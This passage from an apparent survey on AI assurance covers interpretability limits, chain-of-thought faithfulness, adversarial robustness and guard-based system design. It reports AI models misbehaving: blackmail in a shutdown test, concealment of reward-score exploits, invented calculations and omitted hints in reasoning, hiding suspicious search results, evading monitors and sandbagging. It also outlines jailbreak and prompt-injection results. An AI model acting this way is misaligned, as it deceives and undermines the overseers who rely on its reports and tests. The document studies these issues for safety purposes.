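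It also cannot directly show a concept that needs more than one token, such as "prompt injection", and some of its word lists make no sense to the researchers. It shows almost nothing useful in roughly the first third of the layers. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of which describes which. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

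### Setbacks for features and circuits

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, their features should be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in work published in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

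Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, considered other uses, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Sparse autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, recall that improvements repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. Earlier studies that reported successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, had each examined a single example, and their comparisons varied in rigour.

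These two negative results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. They also concern detection more than explanation. A probe can detect information in the activations that the model never uses, so a successful probe doesn't explain an output. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features against which to check the ones a sparse autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data created from features the researchers had chosen themselves. The sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. The rate for a real language model could be higher or lower, but given this result, a readable set of features cannot be presumed complete.

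Circuits have a similar problem, because several can fit the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

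The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps while remaining consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

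Intervention tests did not single out one explanation. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

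Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models and that the problem may not arise in larger ones, but they say anyone who believes this needs to show why. They also discuss the practical reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each correctly predicts what the model will do. That is enough for someone who only wants predictions, but not for an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by editing the network, because the explanations place it in different neurons.

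Researchers behind both the successes and the setbacks in mechanistic interpretability agree that important problems remain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out these problems. Its contributors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who worked on Anthropic's circuit tracing, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who worked on Google DeepMind's negative results.

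### Showing that a mechanism is absent

Assurance often requires evidence that a mechanism is absent. Suppose the company claims that its email assistant contains no mechanism that sends confidential documents to strangers. Researchers might trace a circuit that makes the assistant refuse requests to do this, and confirm its role by intervening on it. The assistant could still contain a second circuit that sends the documents when a request is worded differently. The completeness problem is that researchers would have to account for every mechanism that could have this effect to support the company's claim, and current methods account for only some.

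The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let s be the probability that the search finds the harmful mechanism if there is one, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then has probability 1 if the mechanism is absent and 1 − s if it is present. By the measure of evidence introduced at the start, the weight of finding nothing is

s ÷ (2 − s).

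If s is 95 per cent, the weight is 0.90, which is strong evidence of absence, but if s is 25 per cent, the weight is only 0.14. Nobody knows s for a real harmful mechanism in a large model.

Researchers can try to estimate s by planting a mechanism in a model and then searching for it. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its automatic training scores, and not to reveal this when asked. For instance, the scoring supposedly favoured poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these errors was active in all 100 test conversations. In one example, suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

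This shows that the method can find a hidden goal, but it does not provide a good estimate of s, because the researchers knew what had been planted and could look for related features. A goal that arose by accident might be harder to recognise, and if researchers failed to find it, they would have no sign of what they had missed.

The Jacobian lens has known blind spots. Claude can break a line of text at the right length without any character count appearing in the lens, because this routine computation uses other activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also not appear there if training reinforced it often enough. They recommend using the lens alongside other checks and do not claim it is sufficient. If the supplier is dishonest, the cryptographic backdoors described earlier set a stricter limit, because in some models no efficient search of the parameters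 can find them.

### What partial insight can do

A method that covers a tenth of a model can still refute a claim about the whole model, because one counterexample is enough. Gurnee and colleagues discuss such a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model. During an audit, another AI system told Opus 4.5 to search the web for anything it liked. Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditing system returned made-up results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. In its reply, Opus 4.5 left out these results and described research progress it had invented.

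A reviewer could not tell from the reply alone whether the model had failed to process the results or had processed them and left them out. Partway through the results, the lens produced "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model had therefore represented the results as suspicious before it began its reply. This is a counterexample to any claim that the model alerts users when it detects suspicious material. It also shows developers that the fault to repair is the model's failure to disclose what it detected.

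In another study, Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to check the evidence from a safety test. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from a company's emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Such statements then appeared in only 3 per cent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

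By the rule of three, 180 clean runs would put the blackmail rate below about 1.7 per cent. The intervention shows that this figure depended on the model representing the situation as a test, so it would be a poor guide to real use. The 7 per cent figure is not a good estimate of real behaviour either, because the runs used only six versions of the scenario and the suppression may have disturbed other computations. Still, a reviewer who knew of this result would give the clean test record much less weight, even though the researchers had explained only a small part of the model.

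### The model's own account

A chain of thought looks like the explanation that all these methods are meant to recover. It usually sets out, in ordinary language, steps that lead to the answer. Unlike a justification written afterwards, it can also affect the answer, because the model processes its own text as input when it produces the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activations that the lens reads, the model's accuracy on maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. This suggests that the written steps affected the answer by storing intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to represent internally.

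But the text need not be a complete or accurate record of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The diagram showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text suggested.
- In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the diagram showed no sign of a real calculation.
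- In the third, it needed the same cosine as a step in a longer problem, and the user said that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its text presented this as an ordinary calculation.

The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the user's suggested answer. In the third case the model changed its steps to reach whatever answer the user gave, while in the first it still computed the square root correctly. The researchers had chosen the examples with a good idea of what they would find, and they could not rule out some unseen calculation in the second case. The comparison therefore shows that unfaithful reasoning exists but not how common it is.

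Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models leave out something that influenced them. In their test, which needs no access to a model's internals, they asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

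Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked it again. A tester can estimate how many from how often the model switches to an option that wasn't hinted at. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to each of the others, about 10 of the 200 probably switched by chance.

The hint test measures only one kind of omission. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, but it may need written reasoning to do a long calculation, so the text could be more faithful on harder problems. Text that mentions the hint can still be unfaithful if it overstates or understates the hint's influence. Both models date from early 2025, and a later section covers whether newer ones do better.

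Reasoning text can also reflect what drives a model's behaviour. In the blackmail test, suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test removed most of its written statements about being tested and also changed what it did. The earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI altered statements about testing in the reasoning text, which changed how often models acted covertly. A factor's appearance in a chain of thought is a good reason to investigate that factor.

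We can conclude much less when the text does not mention a factor. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an applicant suspects that the model rejected him because of his postcode. The chain of thought discusses only his income. If the model mentions a factor in 25 per cent of the cases where it uses it, and never mentions one it has not used, the formula for unsuccessful searches applies again, and the omission has a weight of only 0.14 as evidence that the postcode played no part. At 39 per cent, the weight is 0.24. The lender would learn more from a counterfactual test with a different postcode.

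## Whether larger and more capable models close the gaps

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that developers have since replaced with larger, more capable ones. Models closed nearly the whole gap on FrontierMath's hardest level in 14 months, so a company might hope that its malware detector and email assistant will improve as quickly.

More capable AI could help directly, if larger models turn out to be robust and easy to explain, or indirectly, if AI systems do the research that solves the problems. The direct route works only if four claims are true:

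1. Robustness and explanation improve as developers scale their models.
2. The improvement reaches the level that an assurance case needs.
3. Attackers do not gain as fast from the same progress.
4. Developers can demonstrate the improvement to someone who has reason to doubt it.

Most published results show only whether robustness improves, which is easy to mistake for evidence that it improves enough.

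### How far scale takes an image classifier

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far adversarial training can go. They used CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour pictures on which Athalye and colleagues had tested defences in 2018. They trained classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. With training pictures of perfect quality, it is

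L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E.

L is the model's average penalty under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the penalty that would remain even if both were infinite.

Their best model classified 74 per cent of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range. The corresponding figure in 2018 was 47 per cent. Scale, better training methods and a supply of artificial pictures all contributed to the rise.

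The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The best model had used a little over 10²¹, so gaining the last 16 percentage points would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best model. The people also got many of them wrong, and would have averaged about 90 per cent even if they had classified all the remaining test pictures correctly. The team judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. In about two-fifths of these, most of the people and the model made the same wrong choice. Without the 727 pictures, the model scored 79 per cent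 and the people about 96 per cent.

The standard test's specification was therefore wrong for some of these pictures, because it assumed that a small enough change never alters what a picture shows. A model that classifies pictures the way people do can't earn a perfect score, however large it is. But the human study was small, and correcting the test still leaves a gap of 17 points.

The predicted plateau is an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to one type of network and one training method, then extended it far beyond their data. A better method would follow a different curve, and they call for more efficient training and new network designs. Their result suggests that developers won't reach human-level robustness just by spending more on the methods available in 2024.

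### Model size and the attacker's budget

Size alone has not reliably protected language models from attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned open language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers, such as spam filters. They attacked each one by adding a few tokens to a text and changing them until the classifier made a mistake. On film reviews, their strongest attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20 per cent of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

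Adversarial training worked more dependably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power.

Attackers benefit from computing power too. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 per cent of the time as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. For every size of model, the attacker's compute rose more slowly than the defender's. If it rose as the square root, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

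Two of their findings favour the defender. First, the compute needed for an attack starts from a higher level with larger models, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Second, the defender uses compute on adversarial training once, while an attacker who works on one email at a time must use compute again for each one, unless he finds a text that works everywhere. In one of the spam tests, the adversarial training used 0.001 per cent of the compute used for the model's original training. An attacker who then used a tenth of the defender's amount on a single email succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent before the adversarial training.

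This advantage disappears if the attacker changes method. Howe and colleagues trained models against tokens added at the end of a message, then attacked with tokens at the beginning, and no model of any size was reliably protected. When they moved the tokens only a short way back from the end, the larger models coped much better than the smaller ones. Scale thus seems to help a model resist attacks similar to those it was trained on, which makes it less useful against an attacker who adapts.

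Researchers have also seen uneven gains with accidental changes. *FLUKE* (2025) compares three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics questions with small changes of wording. On its measure of fragility, where lower is better, spelling changes scored 10 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 2 for those with 70 and 405 billion. Changes involving negation scored 22, 17 and 18, in the same order, so a larger model may cope with misspellings and still mishandle negation.

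### Longer reasoning

Developers can also scale a finished model by giving it more computing time per answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no training against the attacks. In one test, the model was told to solve an arithmetic problem and to ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. For any fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page, the kind of attack that threatens the email assistant.

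Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers needed an average of 11 attempts to get o1-preview to break its content rules at the shortest reasoning time and 22.6 at the longest. The averages for the three settings in between ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8, so the gain was uneven. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that attackers can use to make the models think less, which makes them easier to fool. Developers could watch for this, since an unusually short chain of thought is easy to notice.

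*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, models that developers have already trained against attacks would gain the most from extra reasoning, which would supplement adversarial training but could not replace it.

In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, extra reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. It hardly helped when attackers reworded requests for harmful information, because the policy did not clearly forbid the new versions. They compare the model following its policy to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law to an unusual case but relies on others to write the law.

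### Superhuman Go programs

Researchers can use the board game Go to study robustness separately from the problem of stating what people want, because its rules define exactly who has won. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. If high average ability made a system robust, Go programs should have been robust early on.

Playing strength did not make KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, robust to attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. Amateurs can learn to recognise the danger, and human experts have used the same strategy to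 beat KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation of the same trick, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, then won 81 per cent of games.
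- They built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. The ring attack beat that too.

The repairs had some effect. When the program from the nine-round defence searched much more deeply before each move, the strongest attacker's success rate fell to 42 per cent. That attacker had needed 26 per cent as much compute as the defender. A program that loses two games in five to a strategy a novice could counter is still not robust. The defending programs had learned to counter particular versions of the ring, but not the ring strategy in general.

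The study dates from 2024, and a later design may do better. Even if one does, the history of Go still weakens the optimist's case. Go programs were superhuman on average for years without being robust, so strong average performance in another field is poor evidence that a system is robust there.

### What has improved in commercial systems

Commercial language models have become harder to break. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has experts attack them before and after release. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests, here about biological misuse. They found one for the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known technique. The newer system took more than seven hours, about 40 times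 as long, and required a new technique.

That is a large gain for assurance, because it would stop many attackers who lack skill or patience. But AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. An expert can break even the improved defence in one working day, then reuse the jailbreak or pass it on. AISI also found that protection was much weaker for requests outside biology, for some companies' systems, and for models whose parameters anyone can download.

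The improvement seems to come more from work on defences than from capability. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to attack and found only a slight correlation (R² = 0.097). Capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Extra capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to converse with a capable model in a code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. This is roughly what one would expect from Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters.

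Results on prompt injection also differ by developer. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from a test of several companies' models:

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
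| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The robustness of OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 was the most robust model in the test, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injection. It credits new safety training for the progress on jailbreaks but gives no rates.

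Anthropic's figures support a reasonable, optimistic forecast. The success rate for a single prompt injection attempt fell from 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.2 per cent for Opus 5, which came out eight weeks later. Four more reductions of the same proportion would bring it below one in 10,000. If that happens, the kinds of prompt injection in this test will have been a temporary gap.

The forecast assumes that attackers won't improve their methods and will give up after a few attempts. Opus 5's failure rate rose tenfold when attackers had 15 attempts instead of one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier and different test, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. A criminal with an automated tool could easily make 100 attempts.

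### Explanations have not kept pace

Larger models do not reliably give more faithful accounts of their reasoning. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered models' chains of thought, or cut them short, to see whether the answers changed. On most of their tasks, the larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. One likely reason is that a capable model can often reach the answer without the written steps, so those steps have less influence on the answer. The models tested are now old and, unlike current ones, were not trained to reason at length.

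The newest evidence points the same way, though it concerns monitorability, or how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It is also better at shaping that text on request, scoring 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this ability, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

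OpenAI adds that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The model may therefore behave better while giving a reviewer less evidence of it. Better behaviour would not make up for the lost evidence, because assurance depends on both. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model other than reading its chain of thought.

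Some of the decline may come from design choices. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If the design is the cause, developers could reverse it, but they would lose whatever efficiency it brings.

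### Showing a reviewer that the improvement is real

Even when a model has improved, its developer must still convince sceptical reviewers, and better models make some of the usual evidence less useful. According to TechFeed, the test behind the Opus 5 figures, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The new test found failures, so the earlier scores partly reflected the limits of the old attacks.

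Even if a future model resisted all 1,130 attacks in the new test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.27 per cent by the rule of three, which is 27 times the target of one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and typical of real ones. Like any static test, the test also provides little evidence about how a model would perform against an attacker who adapts. Comparing suppliers is also hard, because the four large developers whose safety documents VentureBeat examined do not report the same things.

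More capable models may also distort their own tests by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, for example to hide a dangerous ability. AISI has found that models can do this when told to, though it had not seen one do so unprompted in its testing runs. In small models, classifiers that use internal activations detected sandbagging well, while monitors that use only the text became less accurate as tasks grew harder. With a larger model and a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy. This may be because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which a monitor may not be able to tell from deliberate ones.

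OpenAI found that Astra could also sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Both results show that reviewers cannot assume a test that was informative for one generation of models will be informative for the next, though neither shows that models sandbag in ordinary use.

### AI systems as researchers

Even if scale doesn't make models robust, capable AI systems might discover methods that do. They already help find faults. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for weaknesses in Astra before its release. Attackers can also automate their work, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools help defenders who have early access to a model, because they can repair faults before anyone else finds them. But AISI measures progress by the hours an expert needs to break a system,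 and this measure is less informative once a program can do the expert's work.

Automated alignment researchers, AI systems that run experiments on how to make other models behave as intended, could try far more ideas than a human team. They work best when a score shows whether an idea has succeeded, but the score may be wrong. This happened when Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker a request that openly stated a harmful purpose and told it to get relevant information from the target model. The attacker left out the purpose and asked for a general comparison of privacy technologies. The automatic grader counted answers to such questions as successful attacks, although the developer's policy may well have allowed them. Someone had to read the transcripts to discover that the scoring was wrong. A faster automated researcher would have produced more such results and more transcripts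 to read.

Mathematical proof avoids much of this trouble. In October 2026 OpenAI published machine-checked proofs produced by one of its models. A proof checker is a fairly small program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. If the checker accepts the proof, a reader does not need to trust, or even understand, the system that wrote it. A company could therefore use an untrusted model to produce trustworthy evidence.

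The most immediate use of more capable AI systems in assurance is probably to verify ordinary software. Engineers can already prove that a program obeys a precise rule, but few do because the labour is so expensive. If AI systems could write the proofs cheaply, the code that decides which addresses the email assistant may write to could meet a standard once reserved for aircraft and nuclear plants. AI systems might also find ways to calculate tighter bounds on a network's possible outputs, or to train verifiable networks that are larger than the small models in today's verification competitions.

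A more capable AI system still cannot prove that a detector is robust if the detector has adversarial examples within the stated range. It can at most find one of them, and the developers then have to build a better detector. The cryptographic results on backdoors and filters would also stand, as long as their assumptions hold.

Checking a proof also does not establish that the proved statement is the right one. Suppose an AI system proves that the email assistant never attaches a file marked confidential to a message that leaves the company. The proof can be correct even if the assistant copies the salary list into the body of an outgoing email. AI systems could help find these loopholes by proposing cases the rule does not cover, and this might be enough for some rules. Someone must still decide which of those cases the company wants to forbid.

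## Designing a system so that safety does not rest on the model

A company that needs a malware detector or an email assistant today can build the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little harm, without waiting for researchers to make the models robust. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops this approach from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems.

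### The argument for guarding the model

They assume that high confidence in a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of how it works. Testing cannot replace that understanding, but it supports much stronger claims when combined with it. They estimate that if engineers are 95 per cent confident that a program contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, the engineers can expect about 10n more hours without failure. Without that prior confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's result gives only an even chance of another n hours. Engineers who have it need about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing for a program whose copies will together run for 100,000 hours in the first year, and a year without failures then supports a claim about the next.

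Their second premise is that nobody can understand a learned model this well. The evidence on explanations and interpretability supports this for large networks, but the premise is less certain for very small ones, such as the collision-avoidance networks that verifiers can analyse.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with guards. A guard is a separate, usually simpler component that checks or limits a model's effects, and engineers can often build and assure it by conventional methods. This strategy is called fault tolerance because designers accept that the model has faults and try to stop them from causing harm. Aircraft software relies mainly on fault avoidance, which means leaving no faults in the software. Fault tolerance works only if someone can state what the guard has to prevent.

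Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". The safe AI approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, tries to make the model itself reliable through careful training and built-in safeguards. For an email assistant, this means training the model to ignore instructions in strangers' mail. Safe use means designing the system so that the assistant cannot send a stranger anything, whatever the model writes.

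One argument for safe use is that a guard can block a harmful action whichever fault caused it, including faults too rare to find and repair. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. A billion uses will reveal practically all of them, so developers can repair them. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. A billion uses will reveal only about 1,000 of these, and repairing them leaves 99 per cent of the failures.

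The example is less damaging to safe AI than it looks, because retraining a model on one failure can also remove similar faults that nobody has observed. The falling success rates of prompt injection against some commercial models suggest that this happens. Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem", but the evidence shows only that no known method achieves it. They also claim that language models work without any model of the world, but the circuit-tracing experiments described earlier cast doubt on this. The case for guards depends on neither claim, only on the weaker one that engineers cannot yet show that the model is safe enough by itself.

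The two approaches can also work together, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept. If training halves the number of harmful actions a model attempts, the guard has half as many to stop.

### What a guard can perceive

A guard is easiest to assure when it can check a property without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft strays. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a shared road.

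Other outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. If a model proposes a delivery schedule, an ordinary program can confirm that no driver is in two places at once. This check does not depend on how the model arrived at the schedule.

A car in traffic is much harder to guard. The guard can be a conventional program that checks whether a planned manoeuvre keeps a safe distance from every object on the car's internal map. But learned models build that map from camera images and other sensor data. If the models miss a pedestrian, she is not on the map, and the guard approves a manoeuvre that hits her. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this problem prevents strong assurance for many guards.

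A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the problem. An Uber test car struck a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never established where she was heading.

A guard can avoid some of these errors by using its own sensors to check something simpler, such as whether anything solid is ahead. Automatic emergency braking works roughly like this. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers could strongly assure such a system for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour, but that it may give no protection outside them. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions, but not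 at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

Simple guards can also intervene too often. Suppose the car's main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake, which detects only that something is in the way, stops the car abruptly, and the car behind may hit it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a middle layer that uses machine learning to detect possible obstructions early and steer around them gently.

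Nuclear plants have a similar sequence of three systems: one runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. The second system makes expensive shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim depends on the third. Similarly, if the car would need its emergency brake on one trip in 100 and the middle layer handles nine in ten of those cases, passengers experience a sudden stop on one trip in 1,000. If the middle layer performs much worse than expected, the ride becomes less comfortable, but the brake still provides the protection it was assured to provide.

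The email assistant has the same division between easy and hard checks. Ordinary code can compare a recipient's address with a list. A guard that checks whether the body of a message reveals someone's salary has to interpret language, which will probably require a learned model.

### A safe fallback

When a guard intervenes, the system needs something safe to do next. A train can stop, but an aircraft's designers have to give it another way to keep flying. A good fallback for the email assistant is to leave the message in the drafts folder. The malware detector can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, so that an analyst can restore it after a false alarm.

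A fallback that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. Quarantining an unfamiliar file does little harm on an office computer, but it could do a lot of harm if the file belongs to the software that controls a hospital's infusion pumps. A slow fallback may also fail under attack. An attacker could overwhelm the analysts with odd files, as he could with a smoothed detector, and lead the company to switch the quarantine off.

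### The arithmetic of a guard

Suppose that the email assistant attempts a harmful action once in 1,000 uses and that its guard misses one harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 uses. The general formula does not assume independence:

P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(guard misses, given that the model fails).

The second factor can be much larger than the guard's average miss rate. If the model fails on the cases that are hard for it, and the guard misses 30 per cent of those cases, harm gets through three times in 10,000 uses, which is 30 times the rate in the first calculation.

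Ordinary tests can hide this. Suppose that 1 per cent of emails are hard to interpret, perhaps because they mix several languages. The assistant attempts a harmful action on 10 per cent of these and on none of the others, or on one email in 1,000 overall. The guard, which is also a language model, misses 30 per cent of harmful actions on hard emails and 0.7 per cent on the rest. If testers insert harmful actions into emails chosen at random, they will correctly measure an average miss rate of about 1 per cent, but in use all the harmful actions occur on hard emails, where the guard misses 30 per cent. The testers need to test the guard on the assistant's real failures, and they would have to run the assistant about 100,000 times to collect 100 of those.

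The same difficulty limits diverse redundancy, in which designers combine components built in different ways and hope that they fail on different inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one. But, as Butler and Finelli found for conventional programs, nobody can feasibly confirm that the failures are independent, so the benefit in a given system is hard to estimate. Different components can fail together because some situations are hard for all of them. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged her along the road. Two separately trained perception systems might both fail in such a case, because neither was trained on anything like it. An attacker makes joint failure more likely by looking for inputs that defeat both components.

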